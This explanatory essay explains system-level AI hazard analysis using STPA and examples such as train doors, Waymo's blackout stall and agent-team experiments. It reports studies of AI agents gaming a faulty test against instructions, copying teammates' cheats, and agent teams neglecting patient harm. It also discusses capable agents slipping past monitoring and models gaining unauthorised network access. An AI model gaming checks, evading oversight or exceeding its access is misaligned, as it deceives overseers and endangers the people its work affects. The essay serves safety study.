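# Identifying AI Hazards at System Level: Drawing Boundaries Around What Designers Can Control

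## Losses, hazards and systems: the basic terms

Hazard identification is the part of safety engineering in which analysts work out, before any harm occurs, which states of a system could lead to harm. Engineers have long done this for aircraft, chemical plants and railways, and researchers now apply the same methods to artificial intelligence. An AI model is usually part of a larger system. It takes in data from sensors or records, and its output reaches people through an interface. Those people work under the rules of a hospital, a police force or a company. In system-level hazard identification, analysts examine all these parts together, and the hazards they find depend on how much of the system they include.

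The approach comes from System Safety, a discipline that aerospace engineers such as C. O. Miller, Jerome Lederer and Willie Hammer pioneered in the 1950s to cope with the growing complexity of military aircraft and ballistic missiles. Reliability engineering, which aims to keep parts from breaking, later displaced many of their ideas. The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, revived them for systems that depend on software. STAMP, her model of how accidents happen, is older than the book; the European STAMP Workshop and Conference's *Book of abstracts and presentations* (2024) marked twenty years since the paper that introduced it. In a handbook for practitioners, Leveson and Thomas (2018) gave step-by-step instructions for System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. Roel Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial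 Intelligence*, applied the book's lessons to AI and advised readers to "identify hazards at the systems rather than component level". Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, writes that most safety engineering tools are 50 to 70 years old and argues that their assumptions about the causes of accidents are no longer complete.

### Losses and systems

A loss, which Leveson also calls an accident, is an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable. Stakeholders choose which losses to list, so the list can go beyond death and injury. For a spacecraft that was to study the icy moon of an outer planet, the losses in Leveson's book include killing any organisms on the moon with microbes from Earth and leaving microbes there that a later mission mistakes for native life. For an online service, a presentation at the STAMP Workshop (2026) listed loss of revenue, brand trust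 and legal compliance alongside injury and death. For many AI systems in government, the list should include wrongful accusation. Dobbe describes the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities using a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many of the families fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes or cars.

A system is a set of components that act together to achieve a goal. A component is any part of the system, such as an AI model, a sensor, an interface or a human operator. Dobbe's definition of an AI system covers technical artefacts, human agents and institutions, so both the software a police force buys and the force's habits can be part of the system.

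A system's goal determines which parts belong in it. In Leveson and Thomas's example, travellers see an airport as a way to get somewhere else, the local government sees it as a source of revenue, and retailers see it as a supply of customers. An airline's analyst would include the check-in counters and taxiways, while a retailer's analyst would include the shops, though both would be describing the same airport. A system in this sense is a model that somebody imposes on the physical world, and it can always be a component of a larger system. An aircraft's braking unit, for example, is a system to the engineers who design it and a component to those who design the aircraft.

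The environment is everything outside the system that can affect whether a hazard becomes a loss. The system boundary separates the system from its environment and need not be a physical one. Leveson says to draw it so that the system includes the accident-related conditions that designers have some control over, because a list of hazards is most useful to people who can act on them.

### The hazard formula

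Leveson defines a hazard as a "system state or set of conditions" that will lead to a loss when combined with some worst-case environment. She puts the relation in one line:

> Hazard + environmental conditions ⇒ loss

Suppose a chemical plant releases a toxic gas. Whether anyone dies depends on the wind, how many people live nearby and how well the local authorities have prepared for an emergency. The plant's designers cannot control the wind and usually have no say over who lives nearby. Leveson points out that people tend to move closer to such plants over the years, for the jobs or the cheap land. The designers can control the release, so the release is the hazard, and the wind and the neighbours are part of the environment. If gas escapes and nobody is harmed, engineers call the event an incident rather than an accident.

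A state *H* meets the "worst-case" part of the definition if at least one set of environmental conditions *E* would combine with it to produce a loss, however improbable *E* is. A designer therefore cannot remove the toxic release from the list just because the wind nearly always blows out to sea. Analysts consider probability later, when they estimate risk. Leveson's measure of risk combines how severe the damage could be, how likely the hazard is to occur, how likely it is to lead to an accident, and how long people are exposed to it.

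System Safety uses the word "hazard" differently from most people, including pilots, who often call a mountain in the flight path a hazard. In System Safety, the mountain is part of the environment, and the hazard is an aircraft flying too close to it, a condition that designers and operators can work to prevent.

### Why an aircraft in flight is not a hazard

The formula alone is too broad. An aircraft in the air will crash if conditions are bad enough, so flight itself would seem to qualify as a hazard. Leveson and Thomas exclude it by also requiring that a hazard be a state the system should never be in, since a system cannot do its job if it has to avoid its own normal operation. Leveson's reason is that nobody can design an air traffic control system in which planes never leave the ground. Designers can try to keep two planes from coming closer together than the minimum separation, so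 she would have them record a violation of that minimum as the hazard.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards organisations for people who draft standards, defines a hazard more broadly than Leveson does, as a "potential source of harm", and adds that "all products and systems include hazards". Under this definition, a sealed tank of toxic chemicals is already a hazard, and the task is to reduce the associated risk to a tolerable level. Leveson's definition treats the sealed tank as part of the plant's normal state and the leak as the hazard.

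The wider definition suits committees that write rules for products with a danger built into their function, and the guide ranks inherently safe design first among the ways to reduce risk. It also has a separate term, "hazardous situation", for circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard. But almost any state of any system has some potential for harm, so a designer can't learn from a list of such states which ones to rule out. Under Leveson's narrower definition, each hazard can be inverted directly into a safety constraint, a condition that the system must satisfy. For example, "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must maintain minimum separation".

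The same reasoning applies to AI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) deals with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. The corresponding hazard is a state in which the model's capabilities or autonomy exceed its safeguards and oversight. A capable model alone is not a hazard, because its developers set out to build one, just as an aircraft is meant to fly.

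### Hazards and failures

In engineering, a failure occurs when a component or system cannot perform the function specified in its requirements. A hazard is an unsafe state of the system as a whole, and either one can occur without the other.

The Mars Polar Lander is Leveson's best-known example of a hazard without a failure. As the spacecraft descended towards Mars, its landing legs unfolded and gave off spurious signals, as such legs normally do. The software engineers expected these signals only on touchdown, so they had written the software to shut off the descent engines when it received them. The software shut the engines off about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas add that nobody had meant the software to be running at that stage, but the engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor. Both the legs and the software met their requirements. The hazard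 was that the lander was still in the air with its engines off, and the environmental condition was Martian gravity.

A less serious case occurred in Washington state, where a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the devices. The devices worked as designed, but the ferry system came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived to clear the decks.

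Failures without hazards are common too, because engineers design many systems to end up in a safe state when a part breaks. Old railway signals had a weighted arm that dropped to the stop position if the control cable snapped. Air pressure holds a vehicle's air brakes off, so a broken brake line applies them. Safety and reliability can even conflict, because a stronger pressure tank ruptures less often but at a higher pressure, which may do more damage.

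Leveson would agree that the Mars lander's design was at fault. Her point is that the error lay in how the legs and software interacted, so only an analysis that included both could show it. An analyst who went through the spacecraft part by part, asking how each might break, would have had no reason to stop at the legs or the software, because both worked, and more reliable legs would not have saved the mission.

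### The same door in a building and on a train

Leveson's example of an automated door shows how much hazards depend on the surrounding system. An engineer who considers the door alone will probably think of only one hazard, that it closes on somebody. Identifying the others requires knowing where the door will be used.

| Where the door is | What must not happen | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|
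| Building | The door closes on someone | The door must not close while anyone is in the doorway |
| Building | People cannot get out of danger, such as a fire | The door must open whenever someone requests it |
| Train | The train starts with a door open | The train must be unable to move while any door is open |
| Train | A door opens while the train is moving | Doors must stay closed while the train is in motion |
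| Train | A door opens out of line with the platform | Doors must open only when the train has stopped in line with a platform, except in an emergency |
| Train | A door closes while someone is in the doorway | The doorway must be clear before the door begins to close |
| Train | A door that closes on an obstruction does not reopen, or does not close again afterwards | The door must reopen to free the obstruction and then close again |
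| Train | People cannot open the doors to evacuate between stations | There must be a way to open the doors anywhere once the train has stopped |

The second and fourth rows show that the same door behaviour can be safe in one system and hazardous in another. In a building, a door that opens on every request is safe. On a moving train, the same behaviour can let a passenger fall onto the track. The manufacturer could not learn from bench tests of the door alone whether it should open on every request. Leveson concludes that analysts have to work from the top down. They begin with the hazards of the train as a whole, such as someone falling out or being unable to escape, and use these to work out what the door must and must not do.

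Working downwards also exposes conflicts between requirements. For example, doors should open only at platforms, but they must also open anywhere for an evacuation. The designers have to reconcile the two, which is why the table allows for emergencies.

Leveson admits that no tool exists for drawing up the list of hazards. The task takes knowledge of the domain and a fair amount of subjective judgement, and in her view there is no right or wrong set of hazards, only a set that the stakeholders agree is important to avoid. She says this step is usually not difficult and that most mistakes come later in the analysis. This is less obviously true of a new AI product than of train doors, because the AI product's designers have no long record of accidents to learn from.

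### The four steps of STPA

STPA uses these terms and is now a settled procedure. In March 2025, SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), which fixes the method's terminology, steps and deliverables. Vernacchia (2025), in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*, reports that practitioners from more than 47 companies spent five years writing it. AI researchers have also adopted the method. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) follows the usual four stages, but its possible controllers include agents based on language models as well as people, teams and ordinary programs. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STAMP and STPA to identify what could cause people to lose control of systems that contain AI.

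The steps are these:

1. The analyst defines the purpose of the analysis by naming the losses, drawing the system boundary, and listing the hazards and the safety constraints that follow from them.
2. The analyst models the control structure, a diagram of who or what constrains whom and what feedback returns, which can run from machines up to managers and regulators.
3. The analyst goes through each action in that diagram and looks for unsafe control actions, meaning cases in which the action leads to a hazard because it is missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration.
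4. The analyst writes scenarios that explain why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe one might not take effect.

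## Why testing the AI model alone misses hazards

Most AI developers do not start from a list of losses, as STPA does. They start from the model and test it. A benchmark sets the model a fixed collection of tasks and scores its answers. A robustness test checks whether the answers hold up when somebody disturbs the input, for instance by rewording a request or adding noise to an image. An alignment test checks whether the model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it will lie when a lie would help it finish a task. The case against relying on such tests has four steps:

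1. Each test measures a property of one component, the model, under conditions that the tester has chosen.
2. Losses come from what a whole system does, which depends on how the model, the people, the other software and the organisation affect one another.
3. Two systems can contain the same model and differ in everything else.
4. The same test results can therefore accompany a safe system and a hazardous one, so a model can pass every test and still be working inside a hazardous system.

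The automated door fits this pattern, since a door that passes every bench test can still open on a moving train. Anyone who doubts that the argument matters for AI will probably dispute its second step. If the outcome depended almost entirely on the model, a good test of the model would be a good enough test of the system. Researchers have to find out empirically how much the model's surroundings affect the outcome.

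### Necessary but not enough

Drawing on the history of industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that high performance, robustness and good benchmark results for fairness, safety or alignment are properties of a component. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model tells two kinds of case apart. Kroll and colleagues consider these component properties necessary for responsible design but not enough on their own to establish safety. They apply the same argument to large general-purpose models. Such a model may look like a single part with little to interact with, but in their view its developers have only folded many parts, inputs and human choices into it.

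One example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added a new subsystem to the aircraft and argued to regulators that the subsystem's successful record on a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence that it was safe. The record was genuine, but it came from a different aircraft, and the system on the MAX differed in important ways. Nobody told the pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

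Kroll and colleagues also ask what good a bias benchmark or security audit does if a company's leaders routinely ship products that fail it. A test prevents harm only when someone acts on the result, and nothing about the model determines whether anyone will.

Dobbe (2025) had made a similar complaint in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* about the influential *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, in which 96 experts reviewed the risks of general-purpose AI. Dobbe objected to two entries in the report's glossary. One defined the safety of an AI system as the avoidance of harmful outputs. The other defined a system as one or more models combined with components such as user interfaces and content filters, which leaves out the users. Dobbe points out that this boundary excludes some remedies, such as operator training, working protocols and outright bans, before anyone has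 considered them.

His main criticism is that the experts confused safety with reliability. He argues that high reliability does not guarantee safety, because an accurate face recognition system can do grave harm when used by people who want to marginalise a group. He also argues that safety does not require high reliability. Weather models make mistakes, but aviation copes with them because fresh measurements correct the forecasts and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather.

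The weather example depends on the pilots having an independent way to notice that the forecast is wrong, which users of many AI systems lack. Dobbe's conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron also does not follow from his argument about systems alone. If safety belongs only to systems, then no bolt is safe in isolation either, yet engineers build safe bridges out of bolts. His conclusion also needs his premise that general-purpose models are too complex and too poorly understood for designers to rule out unsafe behaviour. He gives a milder answer, "in some ways, yes", when he asks whether general-purpose systems are fundamentally unsafe, and he advises builders of safety-critical systems to consider simpler models.

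*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) brings together health care studies that track what happens to AI recommendations in clinical practice. In 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters. Of these, 67 appeared in the final documentation, while about four in ten did not. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days, and the investigators attributed no serious adverse events to the tool.

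Clinicians do not always catch an AI model's errors. In a randomised study of 457 clinicians, advice from a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and image-based explanations of the advice did not significantly reduce this loss. A hospital therefore could not tell from a model's error rate alone whether its clinicians would catch the errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin add that correct recommendations can also do harm, for example when they send more patients to specialists than the specialists can see.

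### The Waymo cars in San Francisco's power cut

Too many reasonable requests also caused trouble in San Francisco. On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and its traffic lights went dark. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, reported that Waymo's driverless taxis stopped mid-ride across the city. Videos on social media showed several standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

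*Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives Waymo's own account of the weekend. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and a car may also ask for a confirmation check before it goes ahead. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked well in smaller outages. That Saturday, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions and their requests spiked. This created a backlog that delayed some replies, and the delays added to the congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

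The cars caught in the backlog seem to have followed their design while the fleet obstructed traffic, because asking for confirmation was part of that design. But Waymo does not say how many cars stalled or whether all of them were waiting for a reply, and it blames the gridlock mostly on the outage itself. Its account therefore supports the limited claim that a precaution sensible for one car contributed to blocking the streets when many cars took it at once.

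An engineer testing one car at one dark junction would probably have judged its request for remote assistance to be good behaviour. The problem was the number of requests relative to the capacity to answer them, and neither is a property of a car. If requests arrive faster than remote assistants can answer them, the queue grows however well each car drives.

The Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School noted another interaction, in which some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing a street could therefore mean moving particular cars first, which may be difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

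Waymo paused the service during the outage and had the cars pull over. It then began sending the whole fleet information about regional outages, so that cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. This remedy changes the component, but the engineers had to look at the fleet to see that it was needed. They also have to make sure that cars don't make more mistakes at junctions when they ask for help less often.

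### Agents that copied a cheat

Waymo's cars affected one another through a queue and a crowded road. AI agents, models that plan and act with little human direction, can also read and reuse one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way by running 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, fixing the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

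Every agent received a programming problem in which one of the tests that checked the code was set up to expect a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected. Such cheating is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

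Vaid tested agents that all ran the same model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and had instructions not to cheat. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 and 16, with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

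Nobody had planted a cheat in these teams, yet 33% of agents cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which accurately explained that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that had an empty file and no such sentence.

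In another experiment, Vaid added an AI reviewer that read the code and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, so a test of the reviewer alone would have shown that it caught more than 99% of them. But the rejected cheats stayed in the shared file, where other agents could see how to cheat. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, 59 cheated as well, although nearly all the cheats they saw were labelled "rejected".

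How much warnings from honest teammates helped depended on whether the checking system had already accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the file had no label, but 82% cheated if the checking system had marked it as accepted. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater, in which every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The cheating did not last in these networks, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

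These results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The Mars Polar Lander was a pure case of sound parts combining badly, but in these experiments the test itself was faulty.

Showing a model a file of accepted cheats is itself a model test, and Vaid ran it that way, with planted files. But someone has to know that the model will work in a team with a shared file before they would think to write such a test. Vaid therefore recommends that evaluators let agents see other agents' graded work.

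### Agent teams in which nobody checked

Vaid's agents did something wrong after seeing others do it. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams whose agents left something undone. Using five of Anthropic's Claude models, they compared a single agent with a team of nine running the same model. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight coders.

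In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set two goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first goal meant treating at least 27 people. Even if the program treated nobody unnecessarily, the average cost would be:

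> (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between missing patients and overspending. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

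In the second task, a news recommender had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Knowing how each model behaved alone, or even in a team on one task, would not have let someone predict how it would behave in a team on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They had another Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program as a whole, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the models, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. On the recommender, the link was weaker and held consistently for only one model. The coders mostly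 kept to the modules they had been given, which is a virtue in a single agent and something developers train for.

The researchers then changed how the teams were organized but kept the same models. In one version, the manager appointed one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. The table shows the estimated effects of these changes on the sepsis task, pooled across the models, with the single agent for comparison.

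| Arrangement | Gain in share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the ordinary team | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 points | 84% |
| Team with group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with safety lead | 26.4 points | 76% |
| Team with safety document | 15.2 points | 6% |
| Team with safety lead and document | 31.8 points | 62% |

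The document hardly changed how often agents tested the program or noticed harm. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each agent more cautious within its own module. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the recommender, the safety lead and the document together brought teams within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, where an 8-point gap remained. In STPA's terms, the original team's control structure made nobody responsible for the most important safety constraint, and the safety lead took on that responsibility.

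The evidence comes from one family of models, on tasks that the researchers deliberately gave incompatible goals. They also used the single agent's choice as the standard, though that choice could itself be bad. The 84% figure is a statistical association, so it doesn't establish the cause by itself. The trials of the safety lead are stronger evidence because the researchers changed who was responsible and the results changed too.

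### When the model itself is the danger

The hazards discussed so far come mostly from how a model interacts with its surroundings. With a very capable agent, the main source of danger may instead be the model's dispositions, meaning the ways it tends to act across situations. Unlike a train door held shut by an interlock, an agent that understands the monitoring software and access limits around it might look for a way past them if it were pursuing something its developers did not want. It could then defeat safeguards that would have contained an ordinary malfunction, and it could do so in many different systems. An analyst who treats the model as one of twenty components could miss this hazard, however carefully they trace the connections between components.

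Vaid's experiments give this view some support. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even though it saw accepted cheats like those that other models copied, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that in another study, an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

Anthropic's argument for the safety of its models also relies heavily on their dispositions. A model is misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic judges it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe form of misalignment that pervades their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. The company is less confident in its safeguards, and considers it only "somewhat likely" that they would prevent a catastrophe if its models did have this kind of misalignment.

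METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this reasoning. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to alignment training or safeguards. They thought Anthropic's report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

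This verdict suggests that model tests still matter, because METR's main reason for reassurance was limited capability, a property of the model that evaluators learn about largely by testing it. That reassurance may not last. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared about two weeks later, again judged the risk of catastrophe from the July models to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. As capabilities grow, safety will depend more on dispositions and safeguards, in which METR had less confidence.

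Kroll and colleagues reject the whole question of disaster risk "from AI" itself, especially when it draws attention away from how the parts of real systems interact. This seems too quick, because they accept that alignment and robustness are necessary for responsible design. A model that lacks them is therefore a serious problem in its own right, and more so if it can bypass the other safeguards.

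Their emphasis on real systems still matters, because a model's bad disposition can lead to a loss only if the system gives it a way to cause one. An agent inclined to sabotage software can do little damage if it cannot change any code or persuade anyone else to. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated simulation to the internet. In the fourth step of STPA, the analyst asks why a controller might act unsafely, and the answer can include both the model's disposition and the system around it. But a diagram of the system doesn't show how likely a model is to deceive its overseers, so somebody also has to study the model.

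Srinivasan and colleagues kept the model fixed, changed the team around it and got different safety results, which shows that passing model tests does not make a system safe. The choice of model also matters. When Vaid gave different models an accepted cheat to copy, most copied it, but one never did. Developers need model tests, but they have to understand the system first to know which tests to run.

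## How to draw the boundary around what designers can control

An analyst has to decide where a system ends before analysing it. For Waymo's taxis, the system could be one car, the fleet, the fleet with its remote assistants, or all the traffic in San Francisco. Leveson's rule is to include the accident-related conditions that designers have some control over. Because she calls the choice of boundary arbitrary, her rule is a judgement about which boundary is most useful.

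Designers cannot eliminate a hazard that depends on conditions beyond their control. If the designers of a chemical plant defined the hazard as the death of nearby residents, they would have to control the wind, the housing and the emergency services to prevent it. "Uncontrolled release of chemicals from the plant" is a better definition because engineers can address it with stronger tanks or better valves.

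Designers can also break the rule by leaving out too much. Leveson complains that engineers, who often learn little about human factors, "draw convenient boundaries around the technical components" and then attend only to what is inside. In her example, an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia, and the official causes included the crew's failure to go back to basic radio navigation when the flight management system became confusing and demanded too much of them. Leveson suggests it would be more useful to name the cause as a flight management system that confused and overloaded the crew. Only this wording gives the system's designers something to fix. The crew's confusion resulted partly from the cockpit's design, so it belonged inside the boundary.

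The word "some" leaves room for argument, especially with AI, where a company can often influence a condition without being able to settle it.

### Sorting the conditions

Leveson explains the rule through examples and does not break it into steps, but an analyst can follow her reasoning in this order:

1. List the losses that stakeholders want to prevent.
2. For each loss, list the conditions that could contribute to it, whether or not the designers can affect them.
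3. Sort the conditions by who can change them.
4. State the hazard using only conditions that the designers can change.
5. Assume the worst about all the others.

The analyst identifies losses before considering control because, as Leveson and Thomas note, a loss may involve parts of the environment that the designers do not control. An analyst who started with what the designers control might omit a loss that also depends on someone else.

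The table sorts the conditions in two of Leveson's examples. The first involves the designers of a chemical plant, and the second involves the designers of a collision avoidance system, a device on board an aircraft that warns pilots about nearby traffic and advises them how to avoid it.

| Loss | Contributing condition | Who can change it | How the analyst treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents die or are injured | Toxic gas escapes | The plant's designers and operators | Inside the boundary, as the hazard |
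| Residents die or are injured | The wind blows towards homes | Nobody | Outside; assume that it does |
| Residents die or are injured | People live close to the plant | Local or state government, through zoning | Outside; assume that they do |
| Residents die or are injured | Evacuation and medical care are poor | Local or state government, using information from the plant | Outside; assume that they are |
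| Two aircraft collide | The aircraft come closer than the minimum separation | The designers of the collision avoidance system | Inside the boundary, as the hazard |
| Two aircraft collide | Visibility is poor | Air traffic controllers, who can direct aircraft away from bad weather | Outside; assume that it is |
| Two aircraft collide | A pilot is not paying attention | Those who select and train pilots | Outside; assume that the pilot is not |

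Whether a condition falls inside the boundary depends on who is doing the analysis. If the local government were studying the same plant, nearby housing would move inside the boundary, because the government can refuse permission to build it. Two parties can also share responsibility for a hazard. Leveson notes that a plant's designers and a regulator may both be concerned with preventing a release, though the regulator may only approve the design and inspect the plant.

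Assuming the worst also protects designers against later changes. If they assumed that people would live next door, their analysis still holds when a suburb grows up around the plant.

### The rule in symbols

The following notation is not Leveson's, but it makes it easier to see what happens when an analyst moves the boundary. Let *h* be a state of the conditions inside the boundary, *e* a state of the conditions outside it, and *M* the set of states that the system must be in to carry out its mission. Then:

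> *h* is a hazard if (1) there is some *e* such that *h* and *e* together lead to a loss, and (2) *h* is not in *M*.

The word "together" means that the system's state must contribute to the loss. An earthquake that flattens a town kills people whatever the chemical plant is doing, so it does not make every state of the plant a hazard.

Suppose that residents die only if three things coincide: a release of gas (*r*), homes within reach (*n*) and wind blowing towards them (*w*). An analyst who draws the boundary around the plant has

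> *h* = *r*, *e* = (*n*, *w*)

and must assume both the homes and the wind. Any release is then a hazard, and the designers have to prevent every one. If the boundary also includes the planning authority, the analyst has

> *h* = (*r*, *n*), *e* = *w*

and the hazard is a release with homes within reach. There are now two ways to prevent it, by stopping releases or by keeping homes away. (The release could still kill the plant's workers, but that is a separate loss with its own hazard.)

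A wider boundary gives designers more ways to prevent the same loss, so they don't have to rely completely on the few that a narrow boundary allows.

### Checking the wording

After drawing the boundary, analysts have to write the hazards down clearly. Leveson and Thomas suggest stating each hazard as a system, an unsafe condition and the losses that could follow. For example, in "aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight", the aircraft are the system and the violation is the unsafe condition. The analyst then adds the reference numbers of the losses.

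Leveson and Thomas's checks mostly catch entries that do not fit the template. "Brake failure" and "operator is distracted" fail because they are possible causes of a hazard and refer to one component. An analyst who starts from brake failure may overlook other ways an aircraft can run off a runway, such as a pilot landing too fast. "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight" fails because it is circular, since the list of hazards is supposed to define "unsafe". Leveson and Thomas warn against "unintended" and "accidental" for similar reasons. Another check repeats the boundary rule that a hazard must involve factors designers or operators can control or manage.

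They recommend keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. A longer list is hard to review, and gaps in it are hard to spot, so they advise analysts to combine entries and split them into sub-hazards later if the analysis requires more detail. The number is a rule of thumb. In her book, Leveson allows up to a dozen for the most complex systems, though she says most have fewer, and her list for ground-based air traffic control has eight. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* also lists eight hazards for an entire company that develops frontier AI.

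Designers can turn each hazard into a constraint by inverting it. Leveson and Thomas add a second kind of constraint for cases where prevention has failed. For example, if two aircraft come too close, the system must detect the violation and prevent a collision. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a particular device at this stage, because an analyst who writes "install a collision avoidance system" may never consider a better solution.

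### Systems inside larger systems

The chemical plant had two possible boundaries, one inside the other, and most systems are nested like this. A collision avoidance system is part of an aircraft, which is part of an air transport system that also includes controllers, airports and the organisations that train pilots. The people responsible for the larger system control more of the conditions that lead to accidents, so Leveson wants engineers to analyse the larger system first and pass requirements down to the designers of its parts.

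One advantage of identifying hazards at system level is that engineers can choose a solution that requires fewer compromises. Leveson describes a spacecraft launch hazard that engineers might control through the spacecraft's design, the launch site, the launch procedures, the launch control system or some combination of these. If only the spacecraft's designers look at the problem, they have to solve it within the spacecraft, and they may add weight or reduce performance when a change in procedure would have been enough.

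Some hazards arise between components, where no single designer can deal with them. In July 2002, two aircraft collided over the German town of Überlingen after the pilots received conflicting instructions from an air traffic controller and from TCAS, the collision avoidance system that most airliners carry. Neither the designers of TCAS nor those of the ground system could decide alone whether pilots should obey TCAS or the controller. Somebody responsible for both systems had to make that decision and impose it on both as a constraint.

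Leveson's list of hazards for TCAS also shows how a safety device can create new dangers. TCAS could direct an aircraft into the ground, cause a pilot to lose control, or disrupt the ground-based system it is meant to support. The last hazard led to a broad constraint that TCAS must not interfere with air traffic control. The engineers later refined this into limits on interference with ground radar, distance-measuring equipment and radio. A designer who knew only about the device would have had little reason to consider its effect on radar.

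Where the boundary is drawn affects how much designers have to answer for. Leveson holds them responsible only for the factors they can control, but she includes any requirement that the designers of the larger system have passed down to them. For example, the makers of a train door must ensure it stays shut while the train is moving.

### Predictive policing

Dobbe applies the boundary rule to AI with the example of predictive policing, from his earlier work with Deborah Raji. A police force uses a machine learning model to forecast criminal activity and acts on the forecasts. To make the system fair, its developers may check the model's output for bias and correct it. Dobbe objects that a force with biased habits will still make more arrests in the neighbourhoods it already over-polices. Developers may then use records of those arrests to train the next model.

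Tests of the model could miss the problem, as a simplified case shows. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but the police spent twice as many hours in the first and made 200 arrests there and 100 in the second. A model trained on these records forecasts that two-thirds of next year's arrests will be in the first neighbourhood. If the police send two-thirds of their patrols there, and arrests are again proportional to patrol hours, the forecast comes true. The model scores perfectly for accuracy, and each year's records seem to confirm that the first neighbourhood has twice as much crime.

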